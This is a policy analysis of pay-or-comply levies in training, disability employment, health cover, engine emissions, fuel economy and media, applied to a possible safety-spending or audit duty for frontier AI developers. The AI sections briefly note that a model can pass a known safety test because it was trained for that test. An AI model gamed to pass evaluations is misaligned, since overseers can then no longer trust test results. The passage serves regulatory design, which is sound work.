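French companies could comply most easily by buying formal courses, which came with an invoice, and many of the places went to staff who were already well educated. According to Smith and Billett, training was often a perk or a reward for good performance. About 58% of French workers took part in continuing training, compared with 84% in Germany, which had no comparable levy.

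In 2014, a new French law ended companies' general option to spend their training levy in-house instead of paying it. Companies paid a contribution of up to 1% of their wage bill into training funds and no longer had to prove how much they had spent themselves. The government described this as moving from a duty to pay to a duty to train. The law also required employers to review each worker's progress every six years, and larger companies had to add money to the training accounts of workers they had neglected. This part of the duty depended on what had happened to each worker, not on the company's total spending.

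Quebec passed a similar law in 1995 because its government thought employers trained too little. The law required employers to spend 1% of payroll on training or pay the difference into a public fund. As in Australia, employers could count the wages of staff in training, so one that already trained people could often comply by keeping better records.

The law at first covered employers with payrolls above C$1 million, and by 1998 the threshold had fallen to C$250,000. At that level, an employer owed at most C$2,500, which hardly justified the paperwork for the employer or the government. The government raised the threshold back to C$1 million in 2004 and then to C$2 million in 2015, mainly to relieve small businesses.

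Singapore targeted its levy more narrowly, charging employers 1% of the wages of low-paid workers. Employers could recover the cost of approved courses, many of which covered basic education. Smith and Billett judge that the scheme significantly increased training for low-skilled workers, partly because employers couldn't satisfy it by sending managers on courses. They also point out that Singapore's government planned the economy closely and that employers supported the government's goals, so the levy's design may not fully explain the increase.

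### The 2025 call to revive the Training Guarantee

In August 2025, the ACTU called for the urgent revival of the Training Guarantee at 1.5% of payroll. It cited a study that found the number of workers receiving training from their employers had fallen by 14% since 2007. It also argued that employers' spending on training rose by 18% under the original scheme, despite the recession.

The 18% figure matches the rise in private spending as a share of payroll between 1990 and 1993, although the release doesn't give the calculation. Hours of training per employee fell slightly over the same period, so the figure is weak evidence that workers learned more.

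In *Training guarantee*, the ACTU also cites a government review, probably Fraser (1996). According to the ACTU, the review found that the quality of training improved, and that employers who benefited were three to six times more likely than others to report better management attitudes, planning and staff consultation. This evidence is more relevant than spending, but it relies on employers' reports about themselves, and employers that took the scheme seriously may have been better managed to begin with.

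Hall, Buchanan and Considine (2002), in *'You value what you pay for'*, make a different case for a levy. They argue that employers who invest heavily in their workers' skills have a strong incentive to use those skills well. This is plausible for new spending, but it doesn't apply to existing spending that an employer has relabelled, because the employer has invested nothing extra.

*The role of industry and other stakeholders*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report from the early 2000s, records strong opposition to a training levy from the main employer groups. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry argued that compulsion was unnecessary because 81% of employers had provided some training in the year to June 2002. Engineering employers in South Australia said a proposed state levy on manufacturers would make them less able to compete with imports.

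The committee was not convinced that employers were doing enough, but it doubted that the Training Guarantee was the right model and preferred measures aimed at particular industries. It heard that construction levies worked well, and even a builders' association that had at first opposed them now supported them. Smith and Billett are more sceptical, because construction employers consistently spent less on training than employers in most other industries.

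### A duty to spend or a duty to get results

A law could require frontier developers to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety or pay the difference. This would repeat the Australian design, but relabelling would probably be a bigger problem than it was with worker training, because much of a developer's work makes its products both safer and more attractive to customers. Training a model to follow instructions reliably does both, and good security protects the public as well as the company's trade secrets.

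Suppose a developer with a $10 billion research budget must spend 5% of it, or $500 million, on safety, and currently counts $200 million as safety work. If it can reclassify $300 million of existing reliability testing and security, it complies without doing any more safety work. Small Australian employers sometimes paid a $2,000 training levy because keeping the records would have cost more, but a developer facing a $300 million levy could easily afford the accounting needed to avoid it.

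A spending target also discourages efficiency. A developer that finds a way to run the same safety tests for half the money moves further from compliance.

A duty defined by results avoids both problems. For example, the law could require that outside experts, given a fixed amount of time and access, fail to get a model to give them useful help in making a biological weapon. It wouldn't matter how much the developer had spent or how it had labelled the spending.

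But results are hard to define for the harms that matter most. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer was careful, and a model can pass a known test because the developer trained it for that test. A results duty also fits badly with a buy-out price, because a developer whose model failed the biological weapons test could pay to release it even though experts had just shown it to be dangerous.

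An audit duty falls between the two, because it requires the developer to have something done. The Training Guarantee did this too, but it let employers choose who approved a programme and report their own compliance. To close those gaps, an audit law would have to specify who can do the audit, what access they get, which models they examine and whether they must finish before release. Otherwise, a developer could pay for a narrow review of a harmless product and count it as its audit.

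Every developer should also have to file the completed audit, including those that claim full compliance. Australia's tax office dealt with too many employers to examine every claim, but a regulator overseeing about ten developers could read every report.

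## What firms did when the price changed: disability quotas and health cover

Australia's Training Guarantee charged every employer the same price, so we can learn little from it about how employers would have responded to a higher or lower one. Disability quotas are more useful because governments have set the levy at very different levels, and Hungary raised its levy more than fivefold in a single step.

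Under a disability quota, an employer above a certain size must fill a set share of its jobs with disabled workers or pay a levy for each worker it falls short. The cost of complying includes finding a suitable person, buying any special equipment, and covering any gap between the wage and the value of what the employer expects the worker to produce.

Researchers can test the levy's effect by comparing firms just below and just above the size limit. If the limit is 25 workers, a firm with 24 is much like a firm with 25, but only the second faces the levy. If the number of disabled staff jumps between the two, the levy is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

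Some firms may distort the comparison by deliberately staying just below the limit. These are mostly firms that don't want to hire disabled workers, so their absence from the group above the limit exaggerates the jump. To correct for this, researchers also calculate a lower bound by counting the suspected avoiders as above the limit, with no more disabled workers than they already have.

### A low levy in Austria

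Austrian firms must employ one disabled worker for every 25 non-disabled workers or pay a levy. Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2009), in *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?*, put the levy at €206 a month per missing worker in 2006, about 6.3% of the average wage. They compared firms just below and just above the threshold, using official records covering almost 240,000 private firms.

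The final version of *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?* (2013) found that firms with 25 non-disabled workers employed about 0.04 more disabled workers each than they would have without the levy. This is a 12% increase, or one extra disabled worker for every 25 such firms. Some firms held down their size, but the lower bound on the increase was still above zero. Firms large enough to owe two or more places hired 0.08 more disabled workers for each additional place.

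The levy's level mattered within Austria too, as disabled employment above the limit rose further when the government increased the levy.

The 2009 version, whose main estimate was slightly higher, also found that firms responded slowly. Among growing firms that passed the limit, one in 170 met the quota in the first month and one in 33 after two years. About half of the extra disabled workers had already been working for the same firm when they gained official disability status, another 42% had been working for a different firm, and only 8% had been out of work. Keeping workers who become disabled is a benefit, but the levy seems to have done little for disabled people without jobs.

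Austrian firms could not all have complied, however high the levy, because the quota came to 4% of the workforce and registered disabled people made up only about 2%.

### A high levy in Hungary

Hungary's disability quota was 5% of staff for employers with at least 20 employees. Until 2010, employers paid a levy of about €632 a year for each worker they were short of the quota. The government then raised the levy to about €3,505 and did not change the other rules. A disabled employee working 20 hours a week counted in full, so the cheapest way to comply was to hire someone half-time on the minimum wage. The new levy was 1.7 times that wage cost.

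On these figures, the half-time worker cost roughly €2,060 a year. A firm with 20 staff could therefore save more than €1,400 a year by hiring one, even if that person did no work. If wages had been the only cost, we would expect every firm to have complied.

Krekó and Telegdy (2022), in *The Effects of a Disability Employment Quota*, examined the tax returns of nearly all Hungarian firms of about this size. They found no jump in disabled employment at the limit in 2008, when the levy was low. In 2010 and 2011, firms just above the limit employed 0.24 to 0.29 more disabled workers than those just below it, with a lower bound of 0.16. This was a large proportional increase, since firms just below the limit had only about 0.08 disabled workers each.

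The evidence that the levy caused the change is strong. When the government moved the limit from 20 to 25 employees in 2012, the jump at 20 disappeared and a new one appeared at 25. In 2013 and 2014 the effect fell to between 0.12 and 0.15. By then the minimum wage had risen, which made hiring more expensive relative to the levy, and stricter disability rules had reduced the number of people who qualified.

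Even so, most firms paid the levy. Employers filled only 26% of the places the quota required, and levy revenue rose from 0.06% of GDP in 2009 to 0.24% in 2011.

Krekó and Telegdy explain this mainly by costs that the wage comparison leaves out. Few disabled people were looking for work, so finding one could take a lot of time and money. Where disabled people made up a large share of the population, the levy added 0.40 disabled workers per firm, compared with 0.18 elsewhere. Some employers may also have expected a new worker to disrupt the business, or worried that other staff would resent a colleague who was paid to do nothing.

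A regulator that sets a levy just above the visible cost of compliance can therefore expect many firms to pay it rather than comply. The same would be true of an audit levy set just above the auditor's fee.

### Avoidance at size thresholds

The higher levy also led some Hungarian firms to keep their headcount below 20 to escape the quota. Krekó and Telegdy estimate that 1,152 firms did this in 2010, about 12% of all firms with 15 to 25 staff. Most had been just above the limit before the increase. Firms with no disabled staff were the most likely to keep below it.

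Hiesinger's *To Include or Not to Include?* (2022) examined avoidance more closely in Germany, where employers with 20 to 39 staff must employ one disabled worker and those with 40 to 59 must employ two. Its main estimate used about 210,000 observations from official records for 2004 to 2011, each covering one firm in one year. Firms just above the 40-employee limit had, on average, 0.388 more disabled workers than firms just below it. Correcting for avoidance gave a lower bound of 0.201 for this difference.

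Hiesinger estimates that about 2% of firms near the limit adjusted their size. The main estimate's margin of error includes zero, but simpler versions of the calculation and a separate statistical test suggest avoidance.

The firms that would owe the most extra for reaching 40 employees avoided that limit most. An employer with no disabled staff owed an extra €3,060 a year when it reached the limit, and an employer with one owed an extra €1,260. Employers that already had two owed nothing extra and showed no sign of avoiding the limit. Below the limit, firms with no disabled staff grew more slowly and used more workers in very small jobs, who don't count towards a firm's size under the quota law.

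Avoidance was therefore more common under Hungary's high levy than under Germany's low one. The two countries differ in other ways, and the studies measured avoidance differently, but the results within each country are also consistent with firms being more likely to stay below a threshold when they must pay more for crossing it.

### Germany's higher charge for employers with no disabled staff

German employers that pay the levy must still meet the quota for employing disabled people, according to Bayernportal, the Bavarian government's services website. Employers that are at fault can also be fined up to €10,000. But as Hiesinger notes, the authorities imposed only two such fines in 2010, so in practice employers have been able to pay the levy instead of meeting the quota.

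In 2024, Germany added a higher rate for employers with no disabled staff at all. Agentur für Arbeit Freising's *Jährliche Überprüfung der Beschäftigungspflicht von Menschen mit Schwerbehinderung ist angelaufen* (2026) gives the current rates. Employers with 60 or more staff, whose quota is 5%, pay the following for each unfilled place:

- €155 a month if disabled people fill 3% to just under 5% of their jobs
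- €275 a month at 2% to just under 3%
- €405 a month above zero but under 2%
- €815 a month if they employ no disabled people

Smaller employers pay less. An employer with no disabled staff pays €235 a month if it has fewer than 40 jobs and €465 if it has 40 to 59.

The table shows what an employer with 100 staff, which must fill five places, would owe in a year.

| Disabled staff | Levy for the year | Saved by the latest hire |
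|---|---|---|
| 0 | €48,900 | – |
| 1 | €19,440 | €29,460 |
| 2 | €9,900 | €9,540 |
| 3 | €3,720 | €6,180 |
| 4 | €1,860 | €1,860 |
| 5 | €0 | €1,860 |

The first hire saves nearly €30,000 a year because it also lowers the rate on the other four places. Under the 2023 rates, it would have saved only €4,320. The fourth and fifth hires save very little, so many employers have a reason to stop before meeting the full quota.

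Most larger employers meet only part of their disability quota. In 2024, 66% of employers with 60 or more staff met the quota in part, 28% met it in full and about 5% had no disabled staff, according to the Federal Employment Agency report *Arbeitsmarktsituation schwerbehinderter Menschen 2025* (Klaus and Deyerler, 2026).

Of the 181,000 employers covered by the quota, 39% met it in full, 36% in part and 25% not at all. The share that fell short, and would normally owe the levy, was about 61%. It was 60.1% in 2011, so it has barely changed, although the government raised the levy several times in between.

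There is some evidence that the 2024 change worked. The number of employers with 60 or more staff and no disabled workers fell by 18% that year. The German trade union federation (DGB) argues in *Zunehmende Arbeitslosigkeit trifft schwerbehinderte Menschen besonders hart* (2026) that the higher charge also worked in smaller firms. Disabled people's share of jobs rose from 2.9% to 3.0% in firms with 20 to 39 staff, and from 3.2% to 3.3% in those with 40 to 59. But the main employers' federation (BDA) argues in *Vielfalt fördern* that the new rate will not increase the employment of disabled people, and that support would do more than compulsion.

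The unions' figures only compare before and after, and the changes are small. The 18% fall is more persuasive because it occurred among employers facing the €815 rate (€720 in 2024), but that group now contains only about 3,000 employers. Roughly 34,000 of the 45,000 employers with no disabled staff have fewer than 40 jobs and pay a levy of just €2,820 a year.

Germany also has a shortage of disabled jobseekers, though a milder one than Austria's. Employers left 325,000 required places unfilled in 2024, while about 175,000 disabled people were unemployed. Some workers count for more than one place, but many employers would probably still have to pay the levy if every unemployed disabled person found a job.

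### Play or pay in American health insurance

Most Americans below retirement age get health insurance through an employer. Under a "play or pay" rule, an employer must either contribute to its workers' cover or pay the government. Massachusetts, San Francisco and the federal government have each tried one, at very different prices.

| Rule | Charge for an employer that provides nothing |
|---|---|
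| Massachusetts, 2006 law | Up to $295 a year per full-time worker |
| San Francisco, 2008 | About $2,400 or $3,600 a year per full-time worker, depending on the employer's size |
| Affordable Care Act, as enacted in 2010 | $2,000 a year per full-time worker, leaving out the first 30 |

#### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts charge applied to employers with at least 11 full-time-equivalent workers that did not make a "fair and reasonable" contribution to health cover. It was tiny compared with the around $3,600 a year that American employers were then paying towards cover for a single worker, so an employer that provided no insurance had almost no financial reason to start.

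Only a few per cent of covered employers had to pay in the first year. Most already offered insurance, and the test was easy to pass because, at first, an employer needed only to have a quarter of its full-time staff enrolled in its plan or offer to pay a third of the premium.

In state surveys, the share of employers offering cover rose from 70% in 2005 to 76% in 2009, while there was no similar rise nationally. The levy probably caused little of this increase, because the same law required most adults to have insurance, which gave workers a new reason to want it from their employer.

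Massachusetts repealed the charge in 2013 because a federal mandate was due the following year and employers did not want two sets of rules. The federal government then postponed its mandate until 2015.

By 2017, enrolment in MassHealth, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had grown quickly, and many enrollees had jobs. Governor Charlie Baker proposed charging employers $2,000 per worker if they did not provide enough cover. Lawmakers settled on a temporary charge for 2018 and 2019 of up to $750 a year for each worker who used MassHealth or subsidised insurance, except those on MassHealth because of a disability.

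The old charge had depended on the coverage an employer offered, and the new one depended on the coverage workers actually had. This made it harder for employers to comply in name only, but they complained that they had to pay even for workers who had turned down a company plan. The new charge ended on schedule after 2019.

#### San Francisco

San Francisco required private employers with at least 20 workers to spend a minimum amount on health care for each hour worked. In 2008, the minimum was $1.17 an hour for employers with fewer than 100 workers and $1.76 for larger ones. Employers could buy insurance, reimburse medical bills, or pay the city, which used the money to give their workers access to a public health programme.

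Employers could not save money by paying the city, because that cost exactly as much as the minimum they had to spend on any other option. Colla, Dow and Dube surveyed employers in 2008 for *How Do Employers React to a Pay-or-Play Mandate?* Three-quarters had to increase their health spending to comply. About 21% used the city's programme for at least some workers, and there was little sign that employers dropped insurance they already offered.

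*The Labor Market Impact of Employer Health Benefit Mandates* (2011) compared San Francisco with nearby counties and found no clear effect on employment or earnings. Many restaurants added a surcharge to customers' bills, so diners bore part of the cost.

Some employers complied more cheaply by putting the required money into accounts for their workers' medical bills and taking back whatever the workers didn't claim. In 2010, employers set aside about $62 million in these accounts and paid out only about $12 million. The city tightened the rules in 2011 and again in 2014, so that employers eventually could no longer take the money back.

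#### The federal mandate

The Affordable Care Act requires employers with at least 50 full-time-equivalent workers to offer adequate, affordable cover to nearly all staff who work 30 hours a week or more. If they don't, and at least one of those workers gets subsidised insurance elsewhere, they owe a charge, which rises with insurance premiums and reached $3,340 per worker in 2026. Employers whose cover is too expensive or too limited pay a larger sum per worker, but only for the workers who get subsidies.

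Providing insurance usually costs an employer more than the charge. But more than nine in ten firms of this size already offered it before the mandate began, partly because workers pay no tax on it. The mandate therefore could not increase cover by much.

The Affordable Care Act's employer mandate gave employers a reason to stay below its two cut-offs. At the original rate, an employer that offered no insurance would owe nothing with 49 full-time workers and $40,000 a year with 50. *The Employer Penalty, Voluntary Compliance, and the Size Distribution of Firms* (Mulligan, 2020) surveyed 745 small businesses and estimated that between 28,000 and 50,000 firms nationwide were staying below 50 workers because of the charge. The range is wide because the sample was small, but the change in firm sizes was closely related to whether a firm offered insurance.

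The evidence on the 30-hour cut-off is mixed. Moriya, Selden and Simon (2016) found little change in part-time work. Even and Macpherson (2019) found that more people were working part-time against their wishes, especially in jobs where the mandate was most likely to matter. San Francisco's charge gave employers less reason to cut hours, because reducing a worker's week from 31 hours to 29 saved them only two hours' worth of the charge. Under the federal rule, the same reduction could remove the worker from the count.

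### From thousands of employers to ten developers

A flat levy has less effect on firms that pay high wages, and this is the result most likely to apply to AI developers. All three disability studies found it. In Germany, the jump at the limit was 0.588 workers in the lowest-paying quarter of firms and 0.235 in the highest-paying quarter. In Hungary, it was 0.39 in low-wage firms and 0.15 in high-wage ones. A fixed sum matters less to a firm with large costs, as with Cedar in the earlier example.

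The sizes of these effects don't carry over to AI developers. An extra 0.04 workers per firm adds up to a worthwhile gain when thousands of firms are near the limit. With ten developers, the outcome depends on whether the one or two with the most dangerous models have the audit, which an Austrian average can't predict.

A regulator also couldn't test its own levy this way. Hiesinger had about 210,000 observations and still could not measure avoidance precisely. With ten developers, the regulator would have to ask each one why it paid and check the answer against the company's records.

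A shortage of auditors could limit the effect of an audit levy, as the supply of disabled workers limited the effect of the quotas. If few people are qualified to audit a frontier model, a higher levy will mostly raise their fees and bring in more levy payments. But a government could probably deal with a shortage of auditors more easily than a shortage of disabled workers, since ten developers might need only a few hundred auditors between them.

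Avoidance would take a different form. A developer with $50 billion in revenue won't shrink to escape an audit, but one close to a threshold might train its next model with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, or have a partner company do some of the spending, much as German employers turned to workers who didn't count. A regulator with so few companies to watch could investigate each case, but it would need legal power to treat the partner's spending as the developer's own. It could also reduce the incentive to stay below the threshold by starting the levy near zero there and raising it gradually with computing power.

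## Payment options where only a few firms are regulated

No single German or Hungarian employer could do much to change the disability levy it faced. But when a rule covers only a few large companies, each of them can sue, lobby, or warn the government of the consequences if the company doesn't get its way. Frontier developers are in this position, as are the makers of heavy truck engines in the United States, who have had a payment option since the 1980s.

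### Why Congress let engine makers pay

A company can't sell a heavy-duty engine in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies it. In 1977, Congress allowed the EPA to certify some engines that exceed a pollution limit, provided the maker pays a nonconformance penalty on each one. Despite its name, the penalty is a pay-or-comply levy, because a maker that pays it can legally sell the engine and doesn't have to recall it for the extra pollution it has paid for.

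Congress had "technology-forcing" limits in mind when it created the payment option. The EPA sets these limits at a level that existing engines can't meet and gives the industry several years to develop something better. Without the option to pay, a company that tried and failed would have to leave the market. According to EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012), the agency might then have needed to set weaker limits, in case the slowest company couldn't keep up. The same argument could apply to AI, since lawmakers might accept a more demanding audit standard if a developer that narrowly failed it could pay to stay in business.

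Before offering the payment option, the EPA must find that a limit has become harder to meet, that meeting it takes substantial work, and that some company is likely to fall behind for technological reasons. Payment cannot make an engine legal if its emissions exceed an upper limit, usually the previous standard. The scheme therefore combines a firm minimum with a price beyond it, as Weitzman's analysis favoured for testing AI models.

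Tests on engines from the production line establish how much each type pollutes, and the penalty depends on the result. Makers therefore can't choose their own figures the way employers could under Australia's Training Guarantee. The test result also becomes the engine's legal limit, so the maker is liable if engines on the road pollute more.

EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026) lists seven sets of rules since 1985. The first established the general method, and the other six offered penalties for particular limits.

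In a 2002 case, the engine maker Caterpillar argued that the EPA should have published the penalties earlier, so that the company could compare the cost of paying with the cost of complying. The court disagreed. It held that Congress meant the option to pay for companies that had made every effort to comply and failed, and that engine makers should not adjust their efforts to the size of the penalty. This limit is hard to enforce in practice, because once the EPA offers a penalty for a class of engine, any maker of that class may use it.

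### Charging the laggard what it saves

The Clean Air Act requires the penalty to grow with the excess pollution, rise over time, and "remove any competitive disadvantage" to companies that comply. To meet the last requirement, the EPA estimates how much cheaper it is to make and run an engine that exceeds the limit and charges that amount, so it doesn't need to put a value on the harm.

In 2012, the standard for the heaviest diesel engines was 0.20 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour of work, and the upper limit was 0.50 grams. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog and lung disease. The EPA estimated the difference in lifetime cost between an engine at 0.50 grams and one at 0.20. It proposed a penalty in January and settled on a much higher one in September.

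| Extra cost of an engine that meets the limit | January 2012 | September 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | $0 | $8,833 |
| Diesel exhaust fluid | $1,374 | −$6,191 |
| Hardware | $474 | $927 |
| Research, warranty and other manufacturer costs | $71 | $154 |
| Repairs paid for by the owner | $0 | $52 |
| Penalty at the upper limit | $1,919 | $3,775 |

Most of the penalty reflects costs to the truck's owner. The EPA counts them because buyers consider running costs as well as price, so a dirtier engine that is cheaper to run would take sales from a cleaner one. The agency also uses the costs of a company that finds compliance unusually expensive. Charging only the average company's extra cost of $3,219 could have left some compliant makers at a disadvantage.

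The payment for an engine between the two limits is proportional to its emissions above the standard. An engine that emits 0.30 grams is 0.10 grams over the standard. That is a third of the 0.30-gram gap between the standard and the upper limit, so the payment is a third of the maximum, or $1,259.

The first year's penalty is meant only to cancel what a company saves by not complying. It then rises each year, so that a company that keeps paying is worse off than one that complies. The EPA expected the 2012 maximum penalty to rise by several hundred dollars a year and possibly to pass $5,000 by 2015. The exact increase depended on how many engines used the payment option.

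The estimate nearly doubled in just over seven months, mainly because the EPA revised its price forecasts for diesel fuel and diesel exhaust fluid, a urea solution that helps remove nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. In January, the agency assumed the two would cost about the same. By September, it expected fuel to cost at least a dollar a gallon more. An engine maker allowed to pollute more could therefore save its customers money by tuning the engine to burn less fuel and use more fluid.

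Much of the new information came from companies that commented on the proposal, which is an advantage of regulating a few close competitors. A laggard has a reason to understate what it saves by not complying, while its rivals have a reason to overstate it and often know enough about the technology for their comments to be useful. The regulator still has to decide between their accounts, but it has more than one company's estimate to consider.

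### Navistar's bet

In 2001, the EPA told engine makers to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 95% by 2010. Most spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing selective catalytic reduction, which treats the exhaust with a catalyst and urea fluid. Navistar, the maker of International trucks, tried to avoid that equipment by recirculating exhaust gas through the engine. Its engines were cleaner than before but still exceeded the limit of 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour.

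For a while, Navistar covered the excess with emission credits it had saved from earlier years. In October 2011, the company told the EPA that the credits would run out during 2012. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Navistar said it would have to stop making its heaviest trucks and engines for the American market without a payment option.

The EPA gave way quickly, issuing an interim rule on 31 January 2012 that let makers sell engines at up to 0.50 grams, two and a half times the standard, for a maximum penalty of $1,919 per engine. Any maker could use the rule, but only Navistar needed it. The EPA skipped the usual public consultation, saying there wasn't time. In court, it cited the harm to Navistar and its workers, customers and suppliers.

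Mack, Volvo, Daimler, Detroit Diesel and Cummins sued. They argued that:

- the EPA had no good reason to skip the consultation
- Navistar had fallen behind because of its own business decision
- the penalty was too low to protect companies that had paid for compliant technology

Navistar argued that its competitors had no right to bring the case. The court disagreed, because Congress had written the law partly to protect compliant companies from being undercut. The EPA's decision therefore faced well-funded opponents who understood the technology in detail.

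The rivals won in June 2012. In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Brown (2012) quoted their description of the interim rule's only purpose, "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". The court found that financial trouble at one company was not an emergency, so the EPA should have consulted. Although it didn't have to decide either point, the court also thought the payment option was probably inappropriate for a company that had chosen not to adopt a technology that worked, and it was "highly skeptical" that $1,919 was enough to protect its rivals.

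Navistar announced 24 days after the ruling that it would switch to the catalyst system. The ruling may have hurried the decision, but Navistar was also running out of credits, and the EPA doubted that a new engine the company had submitted for approval met the limit.

### The second rule and the second lawsuit

Navistar couldn't change all its engines at once, so in September the EPA issued a final rule with the $3,775 penalty. It rejected most of the rivals' objections. It argued that if companies that had picked the wrong technology weren't allowed to pay the penalty, every maker would have to copy the first method that worked, and nobody would risk trying anything new. It also said none of the critics had shown that Navistar had gained sales or profits from its dirtier engines.

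The argument about innovation is reasonable, but a payment option weakens the pressure to comply, because a company that expects to be allowed to pay if its gamble fails has less reason to prepare a backup.

Some critics also wanted the annual increases to count from 2010, when the limit took full effect. The EPA counted them from 2012, reasoning that nobody could have used the option before then.

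Volvo told Transport Topics, in *EPA Raises Navistar Fines*, that the rule did not provide a level playing field. Navistar's competitors went back to court and won again in December 2013. Judge Rogers (2013), in *Daimler Trucks North America LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*, found that the EPA had changed its test for "substantial work" without giving anyone a chance to comment. The old test was whether substantial work *will be* required to meet a limit. Most makers had already met this limit, so the EPA had rewritten the test to cover past work.

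By then the victory had little effect. The EPA's lawyer told the court that striking down the rule would do no harm because Navistar's circumstances had changed. Daimler had also challenged four of Navistar's engine certificates, but these had expired at the end of the 2012 model year, as the D.C. Circuit (2013) noted.

Navistar lost both cases over the rules but stayed in business while it changed technology, roughly as Congress had intended. Its rivals had to compete for months against engines that the court suspected were underpriced. If a court takes a year to decide whether an AI developer may pay to skip an audit, the model could be on sale that whole year.

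### The fight over the 2027 penalties

The EPA now plans to offer the option again. From the 2027 model year, the nitrogen oxide limit falls from 200 to 35 milligrams per horsepower-hour. In February 2026, the American Trucking Associations asked the agency to let makers pay while they finished developing compliant engines, as KVPR's *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules* (2026) reports. The EPA included the option in a proposal that July. EPA's *Proposed Rule* (2026) says the penalties should not disadvantage makers whose compliant engines are ready.

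The companies' positions depend on how ready they are to meet the emissions limit. International (formerly Navistar) supports most of the proposal but says it invested heavily in meeting the limit and that some alternatives the EPA is considering would "unfairly skew" competition. Volvo also stresses what it has spent. But several dealers who sell Paccar trucks want a lower penalty, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Comment period for EPA 2027 emissions policy changes ends* (2026).

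The dealers' main argument is about diesel exhaust fluid. The EPA counts its cost over about ten years, but the first owner often sells the truck after three or four, and the dealers say buyers ignore the costs after that. If so, the ten-year figure overstates the sales advantage of an engine that uses less fluid. However, a truck that is cheaper to run should also resell for more, so buyers probably consider those later costs to some extent.

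The amounts are large enough to affect sales. Carrier Atlas' *EPA 2027 engine compliance adds $8,000 to $12,000 per Class 8 truck* reports that some makers will offer engines that carry a penalty, while at least one will sell only compliant engines.

On 24 November, eleven Republican senators also urged the EPA to set the penalties at "the lowest legally defensible price point", according to AutoSpies' *Eleven GOP Senators Lean On Trump's EPA To Lock In Diesel*. The rule had gone to the White House for review five days earlier, and the size of the penalties was still unclear. Legal defensibility matters because the law requires the EPA to protect compliant makers, and those makers have shown that they will sue if it doesn't.

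### How Congress cut the fuel-economy penalty to zero

Carmakers in the United States must meet a target for the average fuel economy of the vehicles they sell. Until 2025, those that missed it owed a penalty, which was legally a sanction but in practice worked much like a levy.

In 2024, the federal fuel economy penalty was $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the target. Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties for Passenger Cars* gives the example of a company that would owe $17 million for selling 100,000 vehicles and missing the target by one mile per gallon. Carmakers paid more than $1.1 billion in penalties for the 2011 to 2020 model years.

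For decades, most of the companies that paid were European makers of luxury and sports cars. The big American companies generally avoided paying, partly because they saw missing the target as breaking the law, but that reluctance faded. Just Auto reports that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler and Jeep, paid about $400 million for 2016 to 2019 and another $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020. General Motors paid $128.2 million for 2016 and 2017.

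Stellantis and its predecessor sold roughly two million vehicles a year in the United States. The $400 million comes to about $50 per vehicle, which gave the company little reason to redesign a profitable pickup truck.

In 2016, the regulator moved to raise the rate from $5.50 to $14. Carmakers objected that they had already set their product and compliance plans for 2017 and 2018 based on the old rate, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. This suggests that they had been treating the penalty as a price. The regulator granted part of their request. In 2017, under a new administration, it delayed the increase further, and environmental groups sued.

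In July 2025, Congress set the maximum penalty for missing fuel economy targets at $0 but left the targets in the law. The regulator then told carmakers that they would owe no fines for any model year back to 2022, according to InsideEVs' *The Feds Just Let Carmakers Off The Hook*. Safe Climate Campaign's *Trump regulators to zero out fuel economy fines dating to 2022* (2025) names Ford, General Motors and Stellantis as the likely main beneficiaries. Companies that had beaten the targets were among the losers, because carmakers that missed them no longer needed to buy their credits to avoid fines.

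Congress changed the penalty through a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority as long as its provisions affect federal spending or revenue. Repealing the targets themselves would probably have needed 60 of the Senate's 100 votes. A duty that AI developers can meet by paying, or that only a fine enforces, may therefore be easier to cancel than one backed by a power to stop a release.

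### Streaming services in Switzerland and Denmark

Since 2024, streaming services in Switzerland have had to spend 4% of their Swiss revenue on Swiss films and series or pay the difference to the government. Voters approved the rule in a 2022 referendum. As with Australia's training levy, paying costs a firm the same as complying, so most services will probably invest, since they at least get a programme for their money.

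A service can average its spending over four years, so the first full test won't come until after 2027. Even then, the total invested won't show how much of the spending is new, because a service can count Swiss films it was already buying.

Denmark's rule, also from 2024, is less generous. Every service pays 2% of its Danish revenue, and one that invests less than 5% of that revenue in new Danish productions pays another 3%. A service with 1 billion kroner of Danish revenue therefore owes 20 million however much it invests, and it must invest at least 50 million to avoid owing another 30 million.

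A service that would otherwise invest nothing gains from complying only if the productions are worth at least 20 million kroner to it. But a service that already invests 40 million needs to invest only 10 million more to save 30 million. The Danish design therefore works best on companies that are close to complying and may have no effect on the rest.

Danish politicians first planned a levy of 6%. In 2022, Netflix and other services stopped commissioning Danish series, mainly because of a dispute over pay for writers, directors and actors, but the planned levy added to their complaints. The final levy was lower for everyone and gave credit for investment. It is hard to say how much the stoppage contributed to these changes, but a pause by two or three companies is a serious threat in a small market where a few companies commission much of the drama.

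### Australia's charge on news platforms

Australia passed a law in 2021 to make large online platforms pay publishers for news. Facebook (now Meta) blocked news in the country for about a week. The government softened the law, and Meta and Google then signed deals with publishers worth roughly A$200 million a year. The government never formally applied the law to either company.

This arrangement relied on the platforms wanting to carry news. Canada passed a similar law, and Meta began blocking news there in 2023. In March 2024, Meta said it would not renew its Australian deals. If the Australian government had forced Meta to negotiate, Meta could have blocked news in Australia too.

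The News Bargaining Incentive, which the Australian government announced in December 2024, was meant to remove that escape. A platform with more than A$250 million of Australian revenue would owe a charge whether or not it carried news, so blocking news would save it nothing. Each dollar of deals it made with publishers would reduce the charge by more than a dollar. At a rate of $1.50, for example, $60 million of deals would cancel a $90 million charge. This would give platforms a stronger reason to comply than Switzerland's one-for-one rate does.

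Meta objected to charging one industry to subsidise another, and Google said the plan put its existing deals at risk. The platforms also have the support of President Trump, who threatened in 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations target American technology companies. Australia's levy could therefore lead to US tariffs on exports that have nothing to do with news.

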